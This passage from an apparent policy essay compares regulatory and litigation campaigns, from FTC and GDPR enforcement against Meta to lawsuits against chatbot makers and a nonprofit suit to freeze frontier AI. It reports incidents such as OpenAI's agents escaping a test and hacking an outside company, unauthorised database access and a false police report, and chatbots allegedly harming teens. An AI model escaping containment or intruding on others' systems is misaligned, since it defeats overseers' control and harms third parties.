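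The penalty was about 9 per cent of Facebook's 2018 revenue, yet the company's share price rose when the figure was first reported. Two of the five commissioners dissented, objecting that the company could go on collecting data as before and that the settlement released it and its executives from other possible claims. EPIC asked the court to reject the deal for a similar reason. In 2023 the FTC alleged that the company, by then renamed Meta, had broken the new order as well. Meta disputed this.

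The 2011 order still fits the enforcement view, since without it the FTC probably could not have fined Facebook at all. But the penalty came nearly ten years after the groups' complaint. AI companies may now be at the start of the same process. The FTC confirmed in September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, and in October it demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to reports listed in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). If the FTC finds deception, the first result will probably be an order rather than a fine.

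### Europe's dependence on Ireland

The GDPR lets European regulators fine a company for a first offence, a power the FTC lacks. But when a company operates across the European Union, the regulator in the country of its European headquarters leads the case. Meta, Google, Apple, TikTok and Microsoft have their European headquarters in Ireland, so Ireland's modest-sized privacy office became the main privacy regulator for much of the world's internet industry.

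noyb tested the system on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect. It filed complaints against Google, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, arguing that people who must accept data collection to use a service have not freely consented. The French regulator took the Google complaint, because Google's Irish office did not yet make the relevant decisions, and fined the company €50 million within eight months. The Facebook and Instagram complaints went to Ireland. In 2021 the Irish regulator proposed to accept Facebook's main legal argument and fine it between €28 million and €36 million over how it had informed users. The other European regulators overruled it, and in January 2023 it fined Meta €390 million. The companies' arguments were not identical, but the gap between eight months and more than four and a half years is too wide for that to explain all of it.

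An older complaint by Max Schrems, about data transfers to the United States, took almost ten years. It ended in May 2023 with a €1.2 billion fine on Meta, the largest under the GDPR. Other regulators had again insisted on a fine that the Irish office did not want.

Between 2018 and early 2026, regulators across Europe issued about €7.1 billion in fines. Ireland issued slightly more than €4 billion of that but had collected only about €20 million. A company does not have to pay an Irish fine until a court confirms it, and Meta and other companies have appealed against the large ones. noyb has calculated from the regulators' own figures that only about 1.3 per cent of their cases end in a fine. That number overstates the failure, because many complaints are minor or end in a correction. The Irish regulator can also fairly argue that a fine issued in haste would be easier to overturn. Even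 so, after eight years of a strict law with heavy penalties, the largest companies have paid little of what they have been fined.

New EU rules will set deadlines for cross-border cases from April 2027. They deal with the regulators' delays but not with the appeals.

### The Illinois biometric law

Illinois instead let individuals enforce its biometric privacy law by suing. In 2007 Pay By Touch, which let shoppers pay with a fingerprint, went bankrupt, and its customers learned that their fingerprints might be for sale along with its other assets. The next year the state passed the Biometric Information Privacy Act, with support from the state branch of the ACLU. Before a company collects a person's fingerprint or face scan, it must tell them in writing and get a written release. Anyone whose rights under the act are violated can sue the company for $1,000 if it was negligent, or $5,000 if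 it was reckless or acted on purpose, and can recover lawyers' fees.

Few people used the law until 2015, when Illinois residents sued Facebook over a feature that recognised faces in photographs and suggested whom to tag. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled, in a case about a theme park's fingerprint scanner, that people could sue without showing any harm beyond the violation itself. Facebook offered $550 million in January 2020, but the judge thought this too low, and the case settled for $650 million. That was about 9 per cent of the $6.9 billion that the 6.9 million people covered could in theory have claimed at the legal minimum of $1,000 each.

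Texas passed a similar law in 2009 but allowed only its attorney general to enforce it. The first suit, against Meta, came in February 2022, three months after the company announced that it would shut down its face recognition system. Texas won $1.4 billion in 2024, more than twice the Illinois sum, so a determined attorney general can win more money than private plaintiffs. But the state took thirteen years to sue, and by then the Illinois plaintiffs had already shown that such a case could succeed.

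In February 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that a company breaks the state's biometric privacy law every time it scans a finger without consent. A manager at the hamburger chain White Castle had sued over the scans employees used to reach their pay records and computers. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion for about 9,500 workers. The court noted that judges could award less and invited legislators to look at the question. White Castle later settled for $9.4 million. In August 2024 Illinois amended the law so that each person can recover only once for repeated scans by the same method.

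### What a right to sue does to the arithmetic

A hypothetical case shows why campaigners fight so hard for private lawsuits. Suppose a photo app wants to make face scans of 100,000 people, and asking for proper consent would cost it $3 million in lost users and extra work. Under one law, only a regulator can act, and because it is short of staff, it has a 5 per cent chance of investigating and winning a $10 million penalty. Under the other law, each user can claim $1,000, or $100 million in all. A suit has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding, and the company settles for 10 per cent of the total, close to the share that Facebook paid.

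| | Regulator only | Per-person damages |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the company pays | 5% | 50% |
| Payment | $10 million | $10 million |
| Expected cost of breaking the law | $0.5 million | $5 million |
| Cost of obeying it | $3 million | $3 million |
| Cheaper choice | Break the law | Obey the law |

The payment is the same in both columns, so they differ only in the chance of having to make it. That chance is higher under the second law because a law firm that takes a quarter of the settlement would earn $2.5 million, and can afford to take the risk. A regulator has a fixed budget and other cases. To make obeying the law cheaper than breaking it, the regulator would need a 30 per cent chance of winning at the same penalty, or a $60 million penalty at the same chance.

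The result depends on how many people used the app. If only 2,000 did, a settlement at the same rate would be $200,000 and the lawyers' share $50,000, and few law firms would take the case for that amount. Per-person damages therefore work best when a company does the same thing to many people and they can find out about it. The opposite problem arises if the law counts every scan, as in the White Castle ruling. If the app scanned each of the 100,000 people 200 times, the theoretical total would be $20 billion, and a company might settle even a weak claim out of fear.

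### Do the suits only enrich lawyers?

Business groups have long argued that these cases make money for lawyers and change nothing else. There is evidence for this. The lawyers in the Facebook case received $97.5 million, and only about 22 per cent of the people covered filed a claim. Google paid $8.5 million to settle a suit over users' search terms. More than $2 million went to the lawyers and most of the rest to universities and non-profits, while an estimated 129 million users received nothing. Many defendants in Illinois were ordinary employers whose staff clocked in with a fingerprint. The law lets an employer make the written release a condition of the job, so in many workplaces the practical result of a suit was probably that staff had to sign a release.

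Other cases did change what companies do. In its settlement, Facebook agreed to keep face recognition off unless a user turned it on. In November 2021 it announced that it would delete the face scans of more than a billion people. It cited public concern and unclear rules, so the suit may have been only one cause, and it has since brought back face recognition for narrower purposes. The ACLU's case against Clearview AI, which had built a database of faces from photographs online, is clearer evidence. In 2022 Clearview agreed to stop selling access to the database to most private companies nationwide, although no federal law required it to.

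The ACLU's case also aimed more to change Clearview's business than to win money. This suggests that advocates should judge a settlement by its terms on conduct, and should try to be present when lawyers negotiate those terms.

### Social media design on trial

Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from most liability for what their users post. Lawyers for young people who had become depressed or unable to stop using social media therefore sued over features the companies had designed, such as endless scrolling and autoplay.

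In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their apps and awarded $6 million to the plaintiff, a young woman who had used them since childhood. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. The judge had earlier dismissed the claims for strict product liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for a defect even if it was careful, so the jury did not decide whether an app is a defective product. The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law.

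Two larger cases ended before a verdict. In one, according to *A school district's lawsuit against Meta for mental health costs* (Ortutay, 2026), Meta joined Google, TikTok and Snap in May in settling with a Kentucky school district. Hundreds of districts want the companies to cover mental health costs, and this was the first to reach the point of trial. The campaign group Tech Oversight Project (2026) pointed out that the companies had chosen that test case. The next federal trial for a school district is due in January 2027.

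The states' own trial opened in Oakland in August, and Meta settled less than ten days later (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026). It agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and Texas announced a separate deal worth more than $1 billion (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026). The states had accused Meta of misleading the public about the risks to children and of collecting data from children under 13 without proper parental consent. The judge signed the agreement the same day, so breaking it would now violate a court judgment. Meta (2026) says it will set daily time limits that teenagers cannot turn off, block its apps at night by default and mute notifications during school hours.

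Critics disagree about how much the settlement will hurt Meta. Meta will pay over ten years, and *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* (Rossini, 2026) compares the cost to a small tax and interprets the deal as an attempt to force the same limits on TikTok and YouTube. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Fortune that the deal falls short of what his state had secured alone (Gioino, 2026, *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*). EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) credits years of pressure from families and advocates, but calls for action on the data practices behind the harm. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) replies that no party to a settlement gets everything it wanted.

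The settlement changes the product, which the FTC's $5 billion penalty largely did not. But whether a harmful design is legally a defect remains open, because a settlement sets no precedent and a jury's finding binds only the parties. Plaintiffs who sue AI companies can show that juries are willing to blame a design, but they cannot yet cite an established rule.

### Suits over deaths and chatbots

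Plaintiffs suing over chatbots have one advantage over those suing social media companies, because the company's own model writes the words that the user reads. Section 230 was meant to protect companies from liability for other people's words, so it is probably a weaker defence for chatbots, although the courts have not settled this.

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her case go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for the claims about its design, and declined to rule at that stage that a chatbot's output is protected speech. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for users under 18 in November 2025.

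In January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia, and also settled four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). No jury decided whether the chatbot was defective or had caused the death.

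The suits against OpenAI are more numerous and still open. A California court is handling many of them together, and The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) puts the number at 33. One of the newest suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told KQED that ChatGPT had led the boy to believe that a person of his character was bound to suffer (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*). Another suit, over the death of a woman with epilepsy, alleges that ChatGPT in effect practised medicine without a licence by designing a schedule for tapering the drug that kept her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

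In most of these cases the plaintiffs must prove that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and that this failure was a substantial cause of the death. Causation is usually harder to prove in a suicide, because the company can point to earlier illness or other events in the person's life. But the plaintiffs have the full text of the conversations, which is better evidence than a record of someone scrolling through videos.

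State governments have also sued OpenAI, starting with Florida in June 2026. On 14 October eight more states filed separate suits in their own courts, using the same outside lawyers and many identical passages. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that these suits closely follow the case against Meta. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling parents and the public that its products were safe when they were not. This is easier to prove than a claim over a death, since a state can rely on what the company said and knew. They also accuse OpenAI of using children's data without proper consent, and Iowa added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

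Florida had already asked its judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The judge has not ruled. After the request, though, an OpenAI spokesman said the company had paused training its most capable models until it had further safeguards in place, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* in Claims Journal (2026). OpenAI had another reason to pause, because its agents had broken out of a test in July and hacked an outside company. Still, few of the campaigns in this history got a company to change course so soon after a court filing.

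These states relied on general consumer protection laws, which already have penalties, unlike some newer AI statutes. California requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train a model, but LawAI notes that the law has no enforcement provision of its own. The attorney general would probably have to enforce it through the state's Unfair Competition Law, and had not done so when LawAI wrote. A developer that publishes a vague summary is in much the same position as a website that disclosed in 2014 that it ignored Do Not Track.

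### The suit to freeze AI development

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco under the Unfair Competition Law. The four non-profits are asking for two court orders and no damages. One order would stop the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best on the day of filing. The other would stop AI systems from conducting or directing research into more capable ones, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

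The statute lets a plaintiff challenge any business practice that is "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent". The complaint calls five practices unlawful, according to Bot Mutiny:

- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly
- trying to build AI that equals human intelligence, or superintelligence, which would far exceed it
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing models that break into other people's computers
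- releasing models that their developers may be unable to contain

The evidence for this view consists of incidents and of statements by the companies' leaders. The incidents begin with the July escape and include unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly", and Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

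The plaintiffs must first show that they have a right to sue. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc* (2023), Justice Kelli Evans explained for the California Supreme Court that a private plaintiff must have "lost money or property" because of the practice. The court held that an organisation can qualify if it spends resources responding to a practice that threatens a mission it already had. Money spent on the lawsuit does not count, as the law firm Winston & Strawn noted in *California Supreme Court Ruling Suggests Easier Opportunities to Create Organizational Standing* (2023). The Irreplaceable Education Fund says it moved resources from other work to deal with AI risks. The companies will probably ask whether those risks already fell within its mission.

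Next the plaintiffs must prove that the practices are unlawful or unfair. A practice is unlawful if it breaks some other law. No statute bans the development of superintelligence, so the plaintiffs rely partly on public nuisance, an old doctrine about harm to a community's health or enjoyment of life. The hacking incidents look more promising, since unauthorised access to a computer is a crime. But California's computer crime law covers people who act knowingly, and a company whose agents escaped from a test can argue that it did not know. To decide whether a practice is unfair, judges often weigh its harm against its benefits. The executives' warnings help here because they show that the companies knew of a danger, though they are much weaker proof of how likely it is.

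The requested court order may be the greatest difficulty. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the evidence of safety problems persuasive but considers it a separate question whether a court may suspend a whole field of development. He also objects that the complaint treats incomplete understanding of AI models as if it meant that nobody could control them. A judge would have to define "more capable" and measure it for five companies. California courts can decline to use this statute when a case would require them to set complicated economic policy, and a freeze on AI development seems likely to be such a case.

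Even if the court refuses the freeze, the suit could let the plaintiffs demand internal documents and question executives under oath, provided it survives the first motions to dismiss. A judge could also grant a narrower order, perhaps against testing agents without secure isolation, since the July incident is direct evidence of that practice.

### Liability bills and Europe's directive

Two US Senate bills would change what injured people have to prove, in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would protect developers when someone is harmed because a doctor, lawyer or other professional relied on their tool, provided the developer has published how the model works and where it fails.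 Both bills lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Products already on sale by then stay under the old rules.

| | AI LEAD Act | RISE Act | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect | Developers liable for defective AI products | Developers shielded when professionals use their tools | Makers liable for defective software, including AI, even if they were careful |
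| Who can sue | Injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government | No new right to sue | Injured people |
| Harm covered | Physical, psychological, financial and reputational | Not applicable | Death, physical or medically recognised psychological injury, damage to property or data |
| Help with proof | Ordinary American access to the company's documents | None | Courts can order disclosure and sometimes presume a defect or its effect |

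The last row of the table would matter most to a family in the Habibs' position. Under the directive, a court can presume that a product was defective if the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence. It can also presume the defect, or its link to the injury, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true. A company remains responsible for faults that appear after release if it still controls the software, for example through updates.

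But the directive covers only some kinds of harm. If a bank's model wrongly rejects a loan applicant, she loses money and may suffer discrimination, and the directive covers neither. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law that would have made it easier to sue over such harm when an AI company was at fault, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. The AI LEAD Act's wider list of harms includes financial injury, so it might help her if she could show that a defect in the model caused the refusal.

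The directive may also produce fewer cases than its text suggests, because European lawyers generally cannot work for a large share of the winnings and courts there rarely award damages beyond the actual loss. American law gives plaintiffs less help with proof, but lawyers can earn more from bringing a case. Since January 2026, defendants in California civil suits cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own.

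## The view that the campaigns overstated the harm

Critics of the campaigns think advocates spent two decades trying to prevent harm that mostly would not have happened. Ajit Pai and Brendan Carr, the Republicans who led the FCC in President Trump's first and second terms, hold this view, as do free-market policy groups and some economists. They argue that the open internet survived the 2017 repeal and that Title II had discouraged companies from building networks. Many also think Europe's privacy law hurt small firms and helped Google.

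Few people who hold this view defend blocking. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for conservative state legislators, says it wants Congress to ban blocking, throttling and unfair discrimination while keeping broadband outside Title II. It objects to regulating access providers the way the old telephone monopoly was regulated.

### The predictions of 2017

When the FCC repealed the net neutrality rules, CNN ran a headline announcing the end of the internet as we know it, and others warned that people would get the internet "one word at a time". In a later statement on the FCC's website, Carr listed three predictions he considered typical, which were that broadband prices would spike, providers would charge for each website, and the internet would slow down. In his 2024 dissent, he wrote that fixed broadband speeds had risen 430 per cent since 2017 and mobile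 speeds 647 per cent, while prices had fallen about 9 per cent after inflation. He called the warnings "one of the greatest hoaxes in regulatory history".

The speed and price figures are weaker evidence than Carr suggests. Networks got faster partly because of new technology, including 5G, which carriers began to deploy in 2018. A provider can also speed up every connection and still favour one film service over another. Carr's argument about how providers behaved is stronger. Pai and Carr both pointed out, as Light Reading reported, that providers did not use their freedom to block sites or force content companies to pay for priority, which had been two of the campaign's main fears.

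### What the Wehe project measured

Researchers have, however, tested for throttling. David Choffnes of Northeastern University and his colleagues built a phone app called Wehe, which plays recorded traffic from services such as YouTube and Netflix between the phone and the researchers' own server. It then plays the same recording with every bit inverted, so that the provider's equipment can't recognise the service. If the original is at least 10 per cent slower, and statistical tests indicate that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, the app repeats the comparison. It reports throttling only if the second pair of tests agrees.

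*A Large-Scale Analysis of Deployed Traffic Differentiation Practices* (Li, Akhavan Niaki and colleagues, 2019) analysed 1,045,413 tests that 126,249 people ran between January 2018 and January 2019. There was enough data to judge 144 providers, and 30 of them, in seven countries, were found to throttle traffic. According to Northeastern University, all four major American mobile carriers slowed YouTube. Fortune (2019) reported that AT&T slowed Netflix in 70 per cent of tests and YouTube in 74 per cent but never slowed Amazon Prime Video, while T-Mobile slowed Amazon in about half of tests and rarely slowed Vimeo. Carriers had long said they slowed video to relieve congestion, but Choffnes, one of the researchers, found that they slowed it at all hours.

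Carr was wrong that nothing happened, but the repeal does not seem to have been the cause. Choffnes and two colleagues had already found throttling at T-Mobile and Boost Mobile by October 2017, when Marsden (2017) posted the abstract of their paper, *An Empirical Evaluation of Deployed DPI Middleboxes and Their Implications for Policymakers*. From January to May 2018, Wehe detected unequal treatment 11,100 times at Verizon and 8,398 times at AT&T, according to Common Dreams (2018). The 2015 rules formally remained in force until the repeal took effect on 11 June, though the FCC had already voted to abolish them and was unlikely to punish anyone.

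Wehe also has limits. Its users chose to take part, many of them after reading news stories about net neutrality. The app cannot detect which data plan a user has bought, so some of the slowing may have been a term of a cheaper plan. The tests cannot show whether AT&T meant to favour Amazon's traffic or whether equipment that identifies services by keywords missed it. They also cannot detect slowing at the point where traffic enters a provider's network, which was the subject of Netflix's dispute with Comcast.

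### Why providers were cautious

Critics credit competition for the providers' restraint. Joe Kane of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, told Communications Daily that the broadband market was even more competitive than in 2015 (*Net Neutrality Advocates Saw Risks in Challenging 6th Circuit Ruling*). Raza Panjwani of New America's Open Technology Institute, which supports the rules, told the same publication that the United States was never really "in a rules-free state". Most large providers operate in California and can't easily avoid its net neutrality law. The law firm Perkins Coie wrote in *Why the FCC's Net Neutrality Rules Were Struck Down* (2025) that state laws may lead national carriers to apply the same practices everywhere. The FCC suggested in 2024 that providers also had reason to behave while legal challenges to the repeal were pending, since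 the rules might return.

California's law cannot explain the whole period, because the state agreed not to enforce it during the early litigation and began only in 2021. For almost three years, neither that law nor the federal rules constrained most providers. They did not start blocking websites in that time, but they went on slowing video, and AT&T kept exempting its own video service from data caps until California could enforce its law. This suggests that competition, publicity and the risk of new rules were enough to deter the crudest practices, while subtler favouritism stopped only when a state could punish it.

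California's new federal broadband grant could provide a better test. If the state has to stop enforcing its law, researchers can check whether the exemptions return.

### Did Title II reduce investment?

Critics expect Title II to reduce investment because a provider that fears price controls and cannot sell priority expects to earn less from a new network. Some economic models support them, but in one by Jay Pil Choi and Byung-Cheol Kim, selling priority can reduce investment. Websites pay for a fast lane only if the ordinary lane is slow, so a provider that adds capacity lowers the price it can charge for priority.

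George Ford, an economist at the Phoenix Center, a free-market policy group, produced the most influential estimate in Washington of Title II's effect on investment. He compared investment by American broadcasting and telecommunications companies with that of five other industries from 1980 to 2016. He attributed any gap that opened after the FCC's chairman raised the possibility of Title II in 2010 to that threat, which he estimated had cut investment by about 20 per cent. An earlier version put the loss at $30 billion to $40 billion a year, according to the Benton Institute's *Net Neutrality, Reclassification and Investment*. Pai's FCC relied on Ford's work when it concluded that repeal was likely to increase investment. Truth on the Market's *An Inconvenient Truth* (2023) quoted that finding to argue against restoring Title II.

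In 2024 the FCC, then under Democratic control, rejected Ford's estimate of the fall in investment. One of his comparison industries was transport and warehousing, which had boomed with online shopping and so made investment in telecommunications look weak by comparison. His investment data covered nearly 125,000 businesses, including film producers, though only 2,201 companies provided broadband. The government had also revised the data since he published. When FCC staff repeated his calculation with the new figures, the estimated fall shrank to 6.2 per cent, and they could not rule out that the true effect was zero.

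Ford (2024) replied in *In Response to the FCC…* that the staff had kept comparison industries he had chosen to fit the old data. With five new industries, he estimated a fall of about 17 per cent. A method the FCC had recommended, which weights the industries automatically, gave a fall of about 13 per cent.

Another of his results fits poorly with his explanation. When he extended the data to 2022, the gap widened to about 24 per cent, and he concluded that the damage from Title II was getting worse. But Title II had not applied to broadband since 2018, so if the rules had been holding investment back, the gap should have started to close. Companies may have feared that the rules would return, but it seems at least as likely that something else explains much of the gap.

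Hooton's *Testing the economics of the net neutrality debate* used company filings to compare new capital spending at telecommunications firms with spending at other companies from 2009 to 2018. It found no effect from the rule changes of 2010, 2015 or 2017. The sample had 8,577 companies, 270 of them in telecommunications, according to Quartz's *Researcher says the FCC's central argument for repealing net neutrality has no evidence*. Hooton worked for the Internet Association, a trade group for the platforms. Brogan, who worked for USTelecom, the access providers' trade group, objected in *Study Fails to Show Utility Regulation Does Not Affect Broadband Investment* (2019) that Hooton's data did not measure capital investment.

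The critics' best evidence comes from abroad. Briglauer, Cambini and colleagues (2022), in *Net neutrality and high-speed broadband networks*, counted new fibre connections in 32 developed countries from 2000 to 2021. New connections are a better measure than total spending, which includes trucks and office furniture. They controlled for lasting differences between countries and for changes common to all countries in a given year. Countries with net neutrality rules built 22 to 25 per cent fewer new fibre connections, and the difference appeared after a delay of a year.

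| Study | What it measured | Compared with | Estimated effect of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford's original study | US telecommunications investment, 1980–2016 | Five other industries | About 20% lower |
| FCC staff, 2024 | The same, with revised data | The same five industries | 6.2% lower, not distinguishable from zero |
| Ford, 2024 | The same, with revised data | Five new industries | About 17% lower |
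| Hooton | Capital spending in company filings, 2009–2018 | Companies in other industries | None |
| Briglauer and colleagues | New fibre connections in 32 countries, 2000–2021 | Countries without rules at the time | 22–25% lower |

Even the fibre result is less certain than it looks. The main estimate is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, although the text describes it as significant at the 5 per cent level. Only Australia and New Zealand never adopted rules, and both governments paid for national fibre networks, so their record is weak evidence of what private companies do without regulation. A second method, which used governments' politics and neighbouring countries' rules to isolate the effect, implied falls of 43 to 58 per cent. But it left out the controls for worldwide changes in each year, and an effect that large is hard to believe.

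None of these studies measured what online services gained from the rules, and Briglauer and colleagues say they cannot judge the rules' overall effect on welfare. For the American rules, the evidence is too weak to support either Ford's estimate of huge losses or a confident claim that there were none. The full Title II rules lasted about three years, and companies plan networks years ahead. The federal appeals court that reviewed the repeal called the effect "subject to honest dispute".

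### What the GDPR did to smaller companies

The critics have firmer evidence on privacy. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 for *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). They attributed the exit of about a third of the available apps to the GDPR and found that the number of new apps fell by half after the law took effect. They estimated how much people would have used the missing apps, and concluded that the law reduced both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run.

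Venture capital investment fell too. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), by Jia, Jin and Wagman, compared young technology companies in the European Union with those in the United States. After GDPR took effect, European companies made 17.6 per cent fewer deals each week, and the average deal was 39.6 per cent smaller. The comparison covers only the first months, when investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would behave.

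The claim that the law strengthened the largest companies comes mainly from *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023), which recorded the outside companies that supplied tracking, advertising and similar tools to more than 27,000 popular websites. A week after enforcement began, sites used 15 per cent fewer of these suppliers when they served European users. They tended to drop the smaller ones, so a standard measure of concentration rose by 17 per cent, and Google and Facebook gained share. By the end of 2018 both changes had mostly disappeared, except among advertising suppliers, which regulators had examined most closely.

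These losses are real, but the studies do not weigh them against the benefits of privacy. Suppose a torch app had been copying its users' contact lists and left the store because its developer could not justify the practice. The app study would count its departure as a loss without counting the privacy its users gained. A venture capital study would also not distinguish a start-up with a useful product from one that planned to sell personal data. The fall in suppliers was partly the law's purpose, since each supplier had been receiving information about visitors.

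Some people did value the choice to refuse tracking. Aridor, Che and Salz, in *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (2023), studied a company that collected data from online travel sites. The number of consumers it could observe fell by 12.5 per cent after the GDPR required consent. The company could track the remaining consumers for longer, probably because many of those who refused had already been protecting themselves by deleting their cookies. Nobody has put a monetary value on the benefit to people who refused that could be compared with the lost apps.

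### What the critics conclude for AI

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues for "permissionless innovation", the rule that people should be free to try a new technology unless its opponents can show that it will cause serious harm. He wants regulators to apply existing laws on fraud, discrimination and unsafe products to AI before writing new ones. He also objects to having many different state laws, and has proposed that Congress suspend new AI rules for a "learning period". The GDPR studies support one part of his case, that the fixed costs of compliance are easier for Google to pay than for a company with ten employees.

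Legislators can reduce that problem by exempting smaller companies, as California did in SB 53. The critics' other evidence applies less well to AI. Carr's dissent argued that the platforms were the real abusers of gatekeeper power after 2017, citing Facebook's blocking of links to a Kansas newspaper and Google's removal of California news sites from search results. Google and Meta now build AI models, so his argument is a weaker defense of AI developers than it was of Comcast.

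Campaigners reply that waiting for proof is safe only when someone can repair the damage. A regulator can order an internet provider to unblock a website, and the site is back the same day, but nobody can undo the deaths from an engineered epidemic. The academics who advised Newsom after he vetoed SB 1047 similarly wrote in 2025 that people did not need to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage.

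Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell point out in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used demands for proof to delay regulation, partly by casting doubt on the research. AI developers also hold much of the evidence about their own models. The researchers therefore want early rules that produce evidence, such as requirements that companies document their systems and report incidents. Such rules are a light burden compared with a ban, and critics who want to regulate demonstrated harms need some way to find out about them.

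The argument from irreversible harm can be used against almost any technology, since almost any could cause a disaster in some imaginable future. Campaigners therefore also have to show that the disaster they warn about is reasonably likely and that the proposed rule would reduce the risk without unacceptable drawbacks. But some harms from AI have already happened. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 would justify rules on how developers isolate their tests even under Thierer's standard, though it does not show how likely an AI-made epidemic is.

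### What a failed forecast costs

Carr has used the 2017 predictions against his opponents ever since. In Fox Business' *FCC reinstates net neutrality, FCC Commissioner Carr slams move*, he said supporters had stopped making their old arguments because events had disproved them. The failed predictions had little apparent effect on the outcome, since the FCC restored the rules in 2024 and the Sixth Circuit struck them down because of the wording of the statute. If they did any damage, they probably made people who had once signed petitions harder to alarm a second time, but nobody seems to have measured this.

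Research on tornado warnings offers evidence that false alarms matter. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of warnings had proved false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, a typical difference between places, raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent. People hear tornado warnings far more often than warnings about AI, so the effect may be weaker in politics.

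AI has had false alarms too. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text-writing model, because it feared people would use it to deceive on a large scale. It released the full model that November, saying it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". The caution may still have been reasonable, and a warning can look mistaken because it led people to take precautions that worked. But people who remember only the first announcement may discount the next warning.

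Campaigners can avoid being proved wrong by making forecasts too vague to test, but those persuade few sceptics. Dario Amodei's estimate of the odds that AI goes badly has no date, and only a catastrophe could show whether it was right. A more useful forecast would be, for instance, that within two years another developer's agents will get out of a test environment and into outside computers. In 2017, a campaigner could have predicted that mobile carriers would slow some video services and spare others, and tests with the Wehe app would have confirmed it within months.

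## Can one simple demand hold a broad coalition together?

The five explanations lead to conflicting advice about how a coalition should choose its demand. If public pressure decides the outcome, campaigners need a demand that millions of people can understand and repeat, and they should welcome anyone willing to repeat it. If companies win by shaping the text of laws, or if a duty only counts when someone can enforce it, campaigners need exact legal terms, each of which may drive allies away. The 2014 net neutrality campaign came closest to having a demand that was both easy to repeat and legally exact.

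### How a legal classification became a slogan

The legal dispute in 2014 was over whether internet access counted as a telecommunications service under Title II. Kimball interviewed people who had to make the public care about this. They had trouble with the name "net neutrality" from the start. In 2006 the foundations funding the campaign were looking for consultants to replace it. Tim Karr of Free Press noticed that musicians and video makers were already using the term, and the campaigners decided they had to keep it.

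Net neutrality campaigners found a better phrase in a newspaper. In April 2014 the Wall Street Journal reported that FCC chairman Tom Wheeler's plan would let providers charge companies for access to their "fastest lanes", and it became known as the "fast lane" plan despite his protests. The phrase made it obvious that if some companies paid to go faster, everyone else would be in the slow lane. The Battle for the Net site then set "Team Internet" against "Team Cable". Michael Khoo, who worked on the campaign's messages, thought people chose sides easily because they already disliked Comcast. During the Internet Slowdown protest, websites displayed a loading icon so that users could picture the slow lane without having to read anything.

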